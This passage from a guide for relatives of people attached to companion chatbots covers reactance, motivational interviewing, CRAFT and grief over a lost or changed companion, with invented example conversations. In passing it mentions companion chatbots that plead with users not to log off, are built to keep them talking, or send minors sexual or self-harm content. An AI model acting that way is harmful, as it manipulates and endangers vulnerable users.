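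People may also be touchier when something else has just annoyed them. In *The reactive spiral* (Siegel and Rosenberg, 2024), some participants did a writing task designed to provoke reactance before reading a highly restrictive message, while others did a harmless task first. The two groups did not differ significantly in what they intended to do afterwards. But the first group felt angrier and more threatened, and the task appeared to affect their intentions indirectly through these feelings. The original annoyance did not have to be related to the message. If this is right, it is a bad idea to mention the chatbot just after a quarrel, even if the quarrel was about something else.

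### Why a bond makes the threat larger

Brehm expected reactance, the urge to resist losing a freedom, to be stronger when that freedom is the only way to meet a need. Hungry people, for example, would object more to losing a dish if there was nothing else to eat. Researchers have hardly tested this idea, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. If it is correct, advice to leave a chatbot will provoke the most resistance in people who have nobody else to confide in, and these are often the people whose families worry most.

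Telling someone to stop talking to their boyfriend is more threatening than telling them to stop drinking cola, because it concerns a relationship as well as an activity. If the boyfriend is a chatbot, the advice also implies that they have been foolish to love him. They may then defend the relationship partly to defend their own judgement.

Labels can add to the threat. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that even a positive label such as "mother" can provoke reactance if it feels limiting. Calling someone "lonely" or "addicted" is likely to be worse, even if it is accurate.

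Fransen and colleagues describe how people resist persuasion by going over the reasons they already have for a belief and by thinking of others who share it. A smoker has to do this alone or find another smoker, but someone attached to a chatbot can turn to it for help.

All this is inference from the theory, which also predicts that a product can provoke reactance against itself. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a Florida campaign that portrayed cigarettes as manipulative, which made not smoking seem attractive. A companion chatbot that begs its user not to log off also puts pressure on the user's freedom.

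### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose the brother talks to a companion called Max until three in the morning and has started missing shifts at work. His sister wants to say, "You need to stop talking to that thing." She could change the sentence in four steps.

| Step | Sentence | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You need to stop talking to Max." | Contempt |
| 2 | "You need to get more sleep before work." | The prohibition |
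| 3 | "You could try to get more sleep before work." | The command |
| 4 | "You could try to get more sleep before work, maybe by saying goodnight to Max at midnight or by leaving your phone in the kitchen." | The lack of options |

These rewrites are untested. Each uses a feature from experiments on other topics, and nobody knows whether the benefits add up when one sentence combines several features.

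Step 1 removes the insult in "that thing". Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents who saw the slogan "It's your health, your body, your brain" reported lower intentions to use cannabis than those who saw "Only complete idiots would do drugs". The slogans differed in more than the insult, so the study only partly supports this step. If the sister feels silly saying "Max", she could say "your companion".

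Step 2 changes the request as well as its wording. She now asks him only to sleep, not to leave Max. This makes sense if lost sleep is the main harm, but she has to mean it. If he realises she still hopes to get rid of Max, he may feel manipulated, and researchers count that feeling as part of the threat.

Step 3 has the strongest evidence because many studies have compared commands with suggestions. Step 4 may add little, because extra options helped most when the wording was forceful, and by Step 4 it no longer is. The final version leaves out "but it's up to you" for a similar reason. She might do better to add a reason, such as "I worry about you driving when you're that tired."

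The final sentence is longer and easier to ignore than the original, which is acceptable when the problem is lost sleep but not in an emergency. If the brother says he is going to kill himself, his sister should tell him plainly that she is getting help now, even if he resents it.

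## Holding a first conversation

The sister now has a sentence her brother might accept, but she doesn't know why he stays up until three, or whether he already wants to stop. Motivational interviewing could help her find out. It is a style of counselling, used mostly with people who drink or take drugs, that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of supplying reasons.

Motivational interviewing starts from ambivalence, wanting both to change a habit and to keep it. SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a manual from the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, treats ambivalence as normal and warns counsellors against mistaking it for denial. If a counsellor argues for change, the client tends to defend the habit, so the counsellor tries to get the client to make the case for change instead.

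Much of this method resembles ordinary talk. Miller and Rollnick (2013), who developed it, point out in *Conversations about Change* that people discuss change every day and quickly notice reluctance or willingness in what others say.

### Four basic skills

An open question encourages someone to tell a story rather than answer "yes" or "no". Chen and Hiniker asked their participants, "Can you tell me how your relationship initially started?" A relative could ask almost the same thing. The question suits someone who drifted into the attachment, because they don't have to justify a decision they never made.

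A reflection is a statement that repeats what the person said or guesses at what they meant. SAMHSA gives the example of a client who drinks out of loneliness. The client might have lost a spouse or find it hard to make friends. The counsellor picks the more likely meaning, says it and waits for the client to confirm or correct it.

SAMHSA advises following each open question with two or three reflections, because a string of questions can feel like an interrogation. Some people want little more than those reflections. The autistic man who uses his companion app during meltdowns told Chen and Hiniker about a former therapist who kept giving him advice and asking whether he had tried it. "I just wanted someone to listen and say, 'I get you,'" he said.

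An affirmation recognises something specific the person has done or is good at. The manual recommends starting with "you", as in "You kept going after a bad week", because "I'm proud of you" draws attention to the counsellor. Relatives needn't be strict about this, since many people like to hear that their mother is proud of them.

In a summary, the helper brings together the main things the person has said, then asks whether anything is missing. This shows that the helper was listening and lets the person hear their own reasons again.

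### Noticing talk for and against change

Counsellors call statements in favour of changing "change talk" and statements against it "sustain talk". A person can express both in one sentence. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said she tried not to talk to friends and family too much about her problems, "even though I probably should." A relative who heard only the first half might start arguing with her. It would be better to ask about the second half with a question like "What makes you think you should?"

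In one of SAMHSA's sample dialogues, a client, Jerry, says his wife thinks he drinks too much. The counsellor acknowledges the wife's worry, then asks what concerns Jerry himself. After the counsellor reflects back what he says a few times, Jerry mentions that he has trouble remembering things and finds it scary, without anyone having to tell him that alcohol can affect memory.

Questions about the past can also bring out change talk. One student told Chen and Hiniker that she had given up video games and calls with her friends to text her companion every night. If her brother had asked what her evenings used to be like, she might have brought up the friends herself.

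Relatives will probably find it hardest to resist what counsellors call the righting reflex, the impulse to correct someone and tell them what to do. With chatbots, the usual correction is that the companion isn't real. One woman's chatbot kept telling her something similar, "You should love someone in the real world." She found it painful and went on declaring her love for three or four days, until the chatbot agreed to be with her. Hearing it from a relative would be different, but it would have told her nothing new, because she already knew she was talking to a chatbot.

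The advice on sustain talk is somewhat inconsistent. The University of Washington's *Eliciting Change Talk* suggests asking what is good about the current behaviour, since this helps the person feel heard. SAMHSA advises counsellors to avoid encouraging sustain talk, and a question about benefits will produce some. The question is still worth asking in a first conversation about a chatbot, because the relative may not yet know whether there is a problem, and the answer shows what the person would miss.

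A few counselling techniques are best left to professionals. Counsellors sometimes overstate a client's position so that the client will back away from it, for example by saying, "So you really can't quit because you'd be too different from your friends." The same remark would sound sarcastic coming from a sister.

### Giving information and voicing worry

In motivational interviewing, a helper can give information using a technique called elicit-provide-elicit. The helper asks what the person already knows and whether they would like to hear more, gives the information, and then asks what they make of it. Telling people what they already know damages rapport, according to UNC School of Medicine (2025), and asking first avoids this. University of Washington's *Providing Information Respectfully* adds that the information should be short and free of the word "should".

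If the sister has read that some companion chatbots plead with users who try to leave, she could ask her brother, "What does Max do when you say goodnight?" If he seems interested, she could say, "I read that some apps are designed to keep you talking. Do you want to hear about it?" Afterwards she could ask whether it sounds like Max, and she would learn something even if he said no.

She can voice a worry in the same way, by first asking, "Can I tell you what's bothering me?" If he says no, she should leave it for another day, unless somebody is in danger. The worry should be about something she has seen, such as "You've missed two shifts and I'm scared you'll lose the job," because that is hard to dispute. He can more easily argue with "Max is ruining your life," which is a theory about the cause.

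She shouldn't pretend to have no opinion. A counsellor can plausibly say that the goal is up to the client, but a brother usually knows what his sister thinks. If she hopes he will sleep more, she can say so. If she also hopes he will eventually leave Max, she shouldn't deny it when he asks.

### Talking about the companion

To show respect and avoid sounding dismissive, Chen and Hiniker asked participants before each interview how to refer to their companion, and then used those terms. They didn't test whether this made people more open, but a relative can do the same with little risk. Using a companion's name doesn't imply that it is a real person, any more than using the name of a character in a novel does. Some users may prefer to keep the name private, in which case "your companion" will do.

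The simplest way to acknowledge a person's feelings without endorsing a claim about the chatbot is to make the person the subject of the sentence. If a sister tells her brother "You feel calmer after you've talked to Max" or "You love Max," she is describing his feelings, which he can judge best. "Max really cares about you" is a claim about the chatbot that she probably doesn't believe. If she says it to be kind, he may repeat it later as her opinion.

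He may ask her whether she thinks Max loves him. She could answer, "I don't think Max feels things the way you do. But I can see how much you love Max." This is honest, and she doesn't need to prove it. If he is certain that Max is a trapped person or is sending him secret instructions, he may be delusional, and she needs a different approach.

The most useful questions are about what the companion provides. People in Chen and Hiniker's study gave different answers. One woman, whose friends were busy and lived in other cities, liked not having to wait anxiously for replies. Another wanted someone to work out what she needed without her having to spell it out. A man with an emotionally abusive mother felt unable to tell his friends about his family troubles. A sister might be able to reply to messages faster, but she can't promise to know what someone needs without being told.

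Asking what the companion can't do can also help. One woman felt a loss whenever she saw beautiful scenery on her travels, because her companion couldn't share it. If someone mentions a feeling like that, a relative can suggest a trip together, but it would sound cruel if the relative pointed out the loss first.

A first conversation is too early to ask to read the chats. Chen and Hiniker interviewed people before inviting them to share screenshots, in order to build trust, and let them skip or black out anything. If a parent demands to see everything on the first evening, a teenager may just start deleting chats.

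### A conversation that goes fairly well

In this invented conversation, the sister has picked a quiet evening when neither of them is annoyed.

| She says | Technique | He answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to hear about Max, if you feel like telling me. How did you two start talking?" | Asking permission; open question | "You'll laugh." |
| "You think I'd make fun of you." | Simple reflection | "Everyone else would. I was using it to fix my CV and we just carried on." |
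| "What do you like about it?" | Open question about what it provides | "I get in late and nobody's up. I can go on about my day without boring anyone. Then I look up and it's three." |
| "You can talk without worrying that you're boring, and it's costing you sleep." | Double-sided reflection, with the reason for change last | "I've missed two shifts. I tried stopping at midnight, but I only managed three nights." |
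| "You managed three nights without any help. What made them work?" | Affirmation; open question | "I left my phone in the kitchen. Then I had a horrible shift and went and got it." |
| "Can I tell you what's worrying me?" | Asking permission | "Go on." |
| "I'm scared of you driving when you're that tired. What do you think?" | Honest worry; asking for his reaction | "The drive does bother me a bit. But I'm not giving Max up." |
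| "So Max is good company after a late shift and you want to keep that. You also want to sleep, and the kitchen worked until a bad day. Did I miss anything? What would you like to try?" | Summary; question about the next step | "Maybe the kitchen again. I don't know." |

He hasn't promised much, but she has learned that he goes back to the phone after bad shifts. She might offer to take a call on those nights, if she is willing to be woken. Many first conversations will produce less. If he had only said that he liked Max and slept fine, she could have thanked him for telling her and stopped there.

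She also didn't use every opening. When he said he wasn't giving Max up, she included that in her summary without arguing. But if he had said he had fallen asleep at the wheel, she should have dropped the technique and told him not to drive until he had slept.

### The same opening going wrong

Here she asks the same first question, then gives in to the righting reflex.

| She says | What goes wrong | He answers |
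|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to hear about Max, if you feel like telling me. How did you two start talking?" | Nothing yet | "You'll laugh." |
| "I won't laugh. But you have to admit it's a bit strange." | She judges him before he has told her anything | "Forget it." |
| "You do know it's only predicting words?" | She tells him something he already knows | "Obviously. It still listens better than you do." |
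| "It doesn't listen. It's built to keep you hooked, and you're addicted." | She argues and gives him a label | "I'm not addicted. I could stop tomorrow." |
| "Then stop tomorrow." | She gives him an order | "Fine. I will." |

The first sign of trouble is that he tries to drop the subject. Then he starts to defend Max, and by the fourth exchange he is giving reasons why nothing needs to change. His last answer is the easiest to misread because it sounds like a commitment, but he may have said it only to end the conversation.

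Calling him addicted is especially harmful because the conversation then turns to whether the word is fair. He could agree that he is tired without accepting the word. SAMHSA knows of no evidence that making clients accept a label helps them.

SAMHSA says this kind of friction comes from the relationship, and advises counsellors to change direction or listen more carefully when it appears. The sister can do this at any point: "Sorry, I've started lecturing you. You were going to tell me how it began." If he still doesn't want to talk, she can try again in a few days.

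### How well motivational interviewing works

The average benefit of motivational interviewing is small and fades over time. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol* (2023) pooled 93 randomised trials with 22,776 people who used alcohol or drugs. Right after treatment, people who had received motivational interviewing were doing better than those who had received nothing by 0.48 standard deviations, an estimate based on only six trials. That would put the average treated person ahead of about 68% of the untreated group. The difference was 0.20 at short-term follow-up and 0.12 at medium-term follow-up, when the average treated person would be ahead of about 55% of the untreated group. By long-term follow-up, the difference could have been due to chance.

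Motivational interviewing did no better than other active treatments, such as an educational programme about drugs. It also had no clear effect on people's readiness to change, which it is meant to increase. Cochrane has moderate to no confidence in these results because many of the trials had weaknesses.

Research on exercise has had similar results. Zhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 97 trials in *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes*. Programmes that included motivational interviewing increased activity by 0.45 standard deviations, or about 1,300 extra steps a day. But there was no evidence of a difference when the comparison group got an equally intensive programme without motivational interviewing, so the benefit may have come from the time and attention. There was also no evidence of a benefit after a year.

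Gambling is a closer comparison with chatbot use because neither involves a drug, but the results for gambling are worse. *Motivational-interviewing-informed interventions for problem gambling and gambling disorder* (2025) combined seven trials with 796 people and found almost no effect on how often people gambled, how much they spent or how severe their symptoms were. None of the trials met the proposed standards for showing that counsellors had used the method properly, so it is unclear whether the method failed or the counsellors hardly used it.

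Some evidence links what people say during a motivational interviewing session to how they behave later. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies. Clients who voiced more sustain talk (reasons to stay the same) had worse outcomes later, with a correlation of 0.19. The amount of change talk (reasons to change) did not clearly predict outcomes on its own, but clients whose talk leaned more towards change reduced their risky behaviour slightly more. These links are weak, and people who were going to change anyway may have talked more about changing.

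When counsellors used the method's skills, clients voiced more change talk, but also more sustain talk. When counsellors went against the method, clients voiced more sustain talk but not more change talk. A relative who only avoids arguing may therefore get most of the benefit.

Skill seems to matter most with people who find change hardest. *The influence of age on brief motivational intervention for unhealthy alcohol use* describes a study in which more skilled counsellors got better results whatever the patient's ability to change, while less skilled counsellors were effective only with patients whose ability to change was already high.

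Nearly all this evidence comes from trained counsellors, and relatives have seldom taken part in trials. In the Netherlands, Smeerdijk and colleagues randomly assigned 97 parents of young people with recent-onset schizophrenia to either training based on motivational interviewing or routine family support. The children of the trained parents used less cannabis over the following 15 months, according to Kline, Thibeau and colleagues (2021) in *Motivational Interviewing for Loved Ones in Early Psychosis*. Kline and colleagues knew of no similar trial among such families.

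Kline and colleagues taught the skills to American parents in four one-hour video sessions. Of the 28 parents who answered a survey afterwards, 25 had used the skills with their child, and 11 wanted more sessions or practice. The researchers were testing whether the training was practical, and did not report whether it helped the children. *Evaluation of a Collaborative Care Program for Patients With Treatment-Resistant Schizophrenia* describes another version, which takes seven weekly three-hour meetings. A sister who has only read about the method should expect less than the trials found. She could practise first by asking a friend to describe a small dilemma and trying to go ten minutes without giving advice.

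### What personal stories can change

Deep canvassing is a form of doorstep campaigning in which canvassers swap personal stories with voters and listen without criticising them. Kalla and Broockman (2020) tested it in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*. In their first experiment, canvassers in Tennessee and California visited voters to talk about unauthorized immigrants. They spoke to 2,374 people, each randomly assigned to one of three conversations.

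In the full version, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion and told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. They also asked about a time someone had shown the voter compassion. Then they corrected common misconceptions and explained why they supported immigrants. The short version left out the stories but kept the corrections and arguments. The third version was a brief chat about something else.

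The full conversation made attitudes more favourable by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. Voters who had it strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, compared with 29% among those who had the unrelated chat. The short version had no detectable effect, but it took about five minutes and the full version took 11, so the extra time may explain part of the difference.

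A later experiment, *Listen for a change?*, tested the effects of storytelling and listening separately. Trained canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether the canvasser listened well. The story reduced prejudice for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser but didn't make the conversation more persuasive.

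It matters a lot that the brother thinks well of his sister, because he is then more likely to tell her when things get worse. But she shouldn't expect good listening alone to change his mind. A short, true story about a time she hid a habit of her own might help, as long as he still does most of the talking.

The experiments measured opinions about other groups of people, so they don't show that stories change habits. They may be more relevant to the people around a companion user. If the father mocks his son, he is expressing an attitude towards companion users, much like the attitudes the canvassers tried to change. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later compared three kinds of storytelling and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about another person's experience. The father might soften if his son told him what it is like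 to come home from a late shift to a silent house, though nobody has tested this with companion users.

### Whether listening amounts to approval

Some relatives will object that listening without judging amounts to approval. The worry is reasonable, because the brother already has a chatbot that agrees with him and may tell himself that even his sister is fine with Max.

SAMHSA asks counsellors for "acceptance but not necessarily approval or agreement". In the conversation above, the sister accepted that her brother enjoys talking to Max, but she also told him that his driving scared her. Similarly, the canvassers listened to hostile remarks about immigrants without condemning the remarks, then said what they thought.

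The canvassers' stories worked just as well when the canvassers listened carefully. If listening signalled approval, it should have weakened the stories. But these were single conversations between strangers. A sister who listens for months without mentioning her brother's missed shifts probably does seem to approve. At least once, she needs to tell him what worries her, in words he can't mistake for agreement.

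## Supporting someone over months as a relative or partner

The sister's first conversation ended with her brother half agreeing to leave his phone in the kitchen again. He may manage three nights, as he did before, and then have another horrible shift. What she does over the following months probably matters more than how well she handled that conversation.

The best-tested guide for a relative or partner comes from alcohol treatment. Community Reinforcement and Family Training, or CRAFT, teaches relatives how to encourage a drinker who refuses help to accept it. A therapist sees the relative alone, since the drinker won't come. The aim is to make sobriety more rewarding instead of making drinking more painful. Miller, Meyers and Hiller-Sturmhöfel point out in *The Community-Reinforcement Approach* (1999) that dependent drinkers will endure great misery to keep drinking, so adding more rarely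 helps.

### What relatives learn

Relatives of drinkers first learn to recognise early signs of violence and prepare a safety plan, because some later steps deliberately make drinking less comfortable and the drinker may react badly. A family worried about someone's chatbot use should also plan for suicidal talk, deciding in advance whom to call and who could stay the night.

The relative then maps the habit, a step therapists call functional analysis. She writes down what happens just before the drinking, what the drinker gets from it straight away and how it harms him later. *The Community Reinforcement Approach* (Meyers, Roozen and Smith, 2011) gives the example of a man who goes drinking after work every day because his friends there laugh with him about his job. A new hobby would not replace the pub unless it also gave him sympathy and laughter.

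Communication practice covers much the same ground as motivational interviewing, but the relative and the therapist rehearse real conversations. *How concerned significant others experience Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT)* (2021), by Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues, draws on interviews with 11 Danish women who had taken part in the programme. The women valued communication practice more than any other component. One wife realised that she used to talk around a subject until she and her husband both lost track of the point. The women also learned not to reason with a man who was drunk. The equivalent mistake with a chatbot user would be to bring up their chatbot use at two in the morning, in the middle of a chat.

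Next, the relative rewards sober time with company and praise, and withdraws them when the drinking starts. In an example from Meyers and colleagues, a wife tells her husband at breakfast that she loves watching television with him in the evening, but will now do it only when he hasn't been drinking. If he pours a drink, she politely leaves the room. A stepmother in the Danish interviews, who had been keeping her distance from her stepson, began taking an interest in what he was good at.

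Relatives also learn to let natural consequences happen, for instance by no longer ringing the person's employer with excuses. This is hard in a shared home because, as one of the Danish women pointed out, she had to live there too.

The programme also addresses the relative's own life. Meyers and colleagues describe a mother who has put off finishing her degree to look after her 19-year-old daughter, who uses drugs. The mother might take one evening course and ask a neighbour to look in on her daughter. They report that relatives become less depressed, anxious and angry whether or not the drinker accepts treatment.

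Finally, the relative learns to wait until the drinker is receptive, and to have an appointment ready. Someone who agrees to see a counsellor may change his mind if he has to wait months for a place.

Most of this could carry over to chatbots, but withdrawing company probably doesn't. When the wife leaves the room, her husband loses the person he wanted to sit with, but the brother still has Max when his sister leaves, and can chat all evening. She should be generous with her company however much he has been chatting.

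### How often CRAFT works

An American trial that Miller and Meyers helped to run compared CRAFT with two older approaches. Of the relatives who received CRAFT, 64% got the drinker into treatment, after an average of four to five sessions. The figure was 30% for the Johnson intervention, in which family and friends prepare together, then confront the drinker and press him to accept treatment. It was 13% for counselling that steered relatives towards Al-Anon, a mutual-help fellowship for the families of drinkers.

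Both comparisons may overstate CRAFT's advantage. Al-Anon is meant to help the relatives themselves, so unsurprisingly few drinkers entered treatment. The 30% figure may also include families who prepared for a confrontation but couldn't go through with it. Even so, a confrontation looks like a poor choice for someone attached to a chatbot. They would be labelled and told to stop in front of other people, and could then go home and tell the chatbot about it.

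Later results are weaker. Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, randomly assigned 18 Danish alcohol treatment centres to offer relatives group sessions, individual sessions or only a self-help book. Three months later, 60% of the 249 relatives answered a survey. In it, 29% of those who had attended sessions said the drinker had entered treatment, compared with 15% of those who had only the book. By six months the figures were 43% and 32%.

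These differences could be due to chance. At three months the odds ratio was 2.27, with a plausible range from 0.80 to 6.41. Drop-out adds to the uncertainty. If none of the missing relatives had succeeded, the three-month figures would be about 17% and 8%.

The Danish result has some possible explanations. The relatives had six sessions, about half the usual number, and treatment in Denmark was already free and easy to get, so many of the drinkers who were easiest to persuade may already have entered it. The book also taught CRAFT, so the trial compared two ways of delivering the method and can't show how either compares with doing nothing. For a sister with no CRAFT therapist nearby, a book is a reasonable place to start.

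*‘Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support’* (Siljeholm, Eckerström and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 113 parents of young adults who drank heavily or used drugs to either CRAFT or another structured form of counselling. After six months, 33% of the CRAFT parents and 31% of the others reported that their child had entered treatment. Substance use fell in both groups. Much of the benefit may therefore come from talking to somebody sensible every week, whatever the method.

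All these trials measure how many people entered treatment, which is an awkward goal here because there is no equivalent of an alcohol clinic for someone who is dependent on a chatbot. The most realistic offer is help with a problem the person already complains about, such as insomnia, low mood or loneliness.

### Whether to tell the person

Should the sister tell her brother that she is getting advice about him? In *Potential factors affecting the impact of community reinforcement and family training* (2024), Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues reanalysed the Danish data and found that drinkers who knew about the programme were more likely to enter treatment (adjusted odds ratio 2.29, plausible range 1.13 to 4.63).

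Telling the drinker may not have been the cause, because relatives decided for themselves whether to do it. Those who did may already have had a more trusting relationship, and some who kept quiet may have been close to leaving. Relatives who announced what they were doing may also have tried harder.

It still seems right for the sister to be open about her reading, for a simpler reason. If her brother found a book about changing his behaviour hidden in her bag, he would have good grounds to feel manipulated. She could say, "I was mostly just worrying, so I've been reading about how to be more use to you." A relative who fears violence, though, has good reason to keep this reading private.

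The same analysis found no clear difference between partners, parents and other relatives, or between those who saw the drinker daily and those who saw him less often. It included too few people to rule out such differences, but a sister who lives across town doesn't need to assume she is too distant to help.

### Gambling, gaming and severe withdrawal

CRAFT seems to do less well with habits that don't involve a substance. Hellum and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which problem gamblers had the lowest rates of entering treatment, below 25% in every gambling study. Gaming would be a closer match for long evenings with a chatbot, but there are no solid trial results yet for a gaming version of CRAFT.

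There is a trial for hikikomori, a form of severe social withdrawal first described in Japan. People with hikikomori avoid school, work and socialising, and stay at home almost every day for at least six months. *Family Behavioral Repertoires and Family Interaction Influence the Adaptive Behaviors* cites a survey in which 1.2% of Japanese adults under 50 had experienced it. About 80% of people with hikikomori who used mental health welfare centres had a psychiatric diagnosis. Relatives of someone who hardly leaves the bedroom should therefore consider whether an illness came first and the chatbot is a comfort for it.

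Kubo, Urata and colleagues combined CRAFT with training in mental health first aid (*3-day intervention program for family members of hikikomori sufferers*, 2023). Parents attended three classes of three hours each, two weeks apart, and practised on each other. Their homework began with very small things, such as greeting their child, suggesting something fun or asking for help with a chore. On average, the children were about 35 years old and had been withdrawn for almost 12 years.

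The results were discouraging. Six months later, parents in the programme rated their children as slightly more aggressive than before, and felt more irritable themselves. The number of children avoiding conversation rose from four to seven in the programme's 12 families, but fell from four to two in the comparison group of 13, which had only the usual support. But one person in the programme group began using a support service and another started work, while only one person in the comparison group did either.

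Kubo and colleagues planned to include 80 parents but stopped at 29 because of the pandemic. With so few families and so many outcomes, some differences would appear by chance. Still, the researchers suspect that some parents approached their children too hastily, and they advise holding back when the relationship or the child's mental health is getting worse. For relatives and partners of someone attached to a chatbot, this is a reason not to try every new technique in the first week.

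### A plan for the brother

The sister can start by charting how her brother spends his evenings, ideally with his help. The brother and this example chart are invented.

| What sets it off | What Max provides | A human alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Coming home at midnight to a silent flat | Someone to tell about the day | A short call with his sister on two agreed nights; on other nights a voice message, which she answers at breakfast |
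| A horrible shift | Sympathy without advice | Something to eat with a colleague who worked the same shift |
| Fear of boring people | Endless patience | An old friend who shares his obsession with football and can talk about it for hours |
| An empty day off | Something to look forward to | Sunday lunch at his sister's |
| Lying awake at two | Distraction | None at that hour; an audiobook, and a doctor's appointment if it goes on |

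None of these people will be as patient or available as Max, so they have to offer something Max can't, such as a hot meal or a lift home. Miller and colleagues describe a study in which drinkers did better if they could go to an alcohol-free club where they could enjoy themselves. The study was about alcohol, but it supports the idea of adding company before taking anything away.

In the first week, the sister doesn't try to change how her brother uses the chatbot. She tells him what she is doing, works on the map and decides which nights she can bear to be woken. She also goes back to her choir on Thursdays and tells him her phone will be off then. If he has talked about suicide, she arranges for someone else to be available when she isn't.

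The calls and the Sunday lunches start in the second week. She doesn't mention Max unless he does, and when he turns up rested, she tells him how much she enjoyed the afternoon. She warns him that she will stop ringing his manager with excuses. But she won't let him drive when he is exhausted, because a crash is too serious a consequence to let him learn from.

In the third week, she asks whether he wants to try an experiment, such as saying goodnight to Max at midnight for a week. He sets the terms. Miller and colleagues report that drinkers who could choose whether to try a period of abstinence were more likely to abstain than those who were firmly told to. If he goes back to the phone after a bad shift, she asks what happened that night. Perhaps the colleague had gone straight home. They then change the map accordingly.

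At the end of the fourth week, they look at how he has slept, how many shifts he has missed and whom he has seen. If he complains about being tired, she can say, "There's a doctor's appointment free on Tuesday. Shall I come with you?" If he says no, she lets it go and waits for another chance to bring it up.

Four weeks is short compared with the CRAFT trials, which looked for results after three and six months. If her brother sleeps properly and keeps his job but still talks to Max every evening, the plan has worked, because the goal was to reduce the harm. If nothing has changed, she should still keep the lunches going, because they do him some good and shouldn't depend on his progress.

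### Taking the device or deleting the companion

Deleting an adult's chatbot app is nearly always a mistake, though some relatives will want to because they find this plan too slow. He can open a new account within minutes, and he now has a reason to hide it. He may also have lost months of conversations for good because someone he trusted deleted them. Taking his phone is worse in one respect, because it also cuts him off from his friends and from crisis lines.

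The ChatGPT users who became less lonely after two weeks without AI had agreed to stop and were paid for it. Having a choice also seems to matter to people who lose an AI companion. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users protested under the slogan #Keep4o. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of that protest in which how users judged the change depended partly on whether they still had any choice.

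Parents of a minor are in a different position because they are responsible for the child's safety. If a chatbot is sending a 13-year-old sexual messages or encouraging self-harm, the parents have to end the contact that day, however angry the child becomes. They should save the chats first, since a doctor or the police may need to see them. They should also stay close to the child that evening, ask directly about suicide and make clear that the child isn't in trouble.

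When the danger is less immediate, parents can start with limits that they can later relax, such as charging phones outside the bedroom. A 16-year-old can help set the rules, but a nine-year-old mostly can't. If parents have to remove the app, a few days' notice and a chance to say goodbye may make the loss easier. Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. But nobody has tested this with parents and children, and a warning also gives a teenager time to set up another account.

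Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, then removed their access to open-ended chat in late 2025. It did so for safety, after a 14-year-old user's suicide, but some users found the loss very distressing. A parent who is right to remove a chatbot may likewise need to support a grieving child.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Often the family has no decision to make, because the company changes the product or shuts it down. Do and colleagues found 30 such disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026. In 20, the company didn't give users adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations.

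*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o protest, reports that users often describe losing a chatbot as a bereavement. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, most of the 58 users in another study called the loss a death, literally or as a metaphor, and many tried to rebuild their companion on another platform. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which Replika users predicted how much they would mourn various losses. They expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and less only than a beloved pet. Although these are predictions rather than reports of actual grief, they give a puzzled relative a useful guide, because most people know how to behave when someone's dog has died.

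*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study of 54,861 Reddit posts from the month before and the month after two chatbot updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play, and from 20% to 33% after ChatGPT moved to GPT-5, which OpenAI had announced in advance. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

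Do and colleagues studied 19 disruptions and about seven million posts and comments. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when a disruption began. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 11%, though the plausible range is from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Loneliness increased considerably more after disruptions where the company offered no practical help. Software classified the posts by their wording, so these figures measure the mood of a forum, not the number of people in danger. They still justify asking a grieving user about suicide and checking on them more often for a couple of weeks.

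A companion can also change without announcement. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 22% of the forum's discussions about models included complaints that a companion's personality had drifted, even when the version had stayed the same. One user wrote that after time away "he feels kinda...different?" A relative may notice only that the person is miserable and won't say why.

The loss is harder to mourn when the companion is still there but seems to be someone else. Psychologists call a loss without a clear ending "ambiguous", as when someone goes missing. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) recommends that companies give users an explicit ending and steer them towards human connection. A relative can do something similar by asking what the companion was like or helping to save the old conversations. If the person wants to write a farewell letter, they shouldn't have to hide it.

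When someone loses a chatbot they are attached to, the worst response is triumph. If an update erased Max, her brother's chatbot, and a sister said, "Well, now you can meet a real person," he would learn that she had been waiting for this. He could set up a new Max by that evening, and he would tell her less about it. It would be better to say, "I'm sorry. I know you talked to him every night. Do you want to come over?"

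His loss may make him more willing to accept help, and CRAFT teaches relatives to watch for such moments. But on the first night he needs company, and the sister can leave the doctor's appointment until he has slept. If he decides to rebuild Max, she doesn't have to help him or try to stop him. She can keep the Sunday lunches going either way.

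## Responding to false beliefs that a chatbot has encouraged

The brother knows that Max is software. Suppose instead that he came to believe Max was a person trapped in a company's computers, and that he had to quit his job to free Max. His sister would first need to find out how firmly he believed this. Sunday lunches and a better-worded request to get some sleep wouldn't change his mind.

### Mistakes, unusual ideas and delusions

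Someone with a mistaken belief, such as thinking a chatbot looked up a fact that it made up, will usually accept a correction based on ordinary evidence. Someone with an unusual conviction is harder to persuade but still has some doubt, while someone with a delusion has none.

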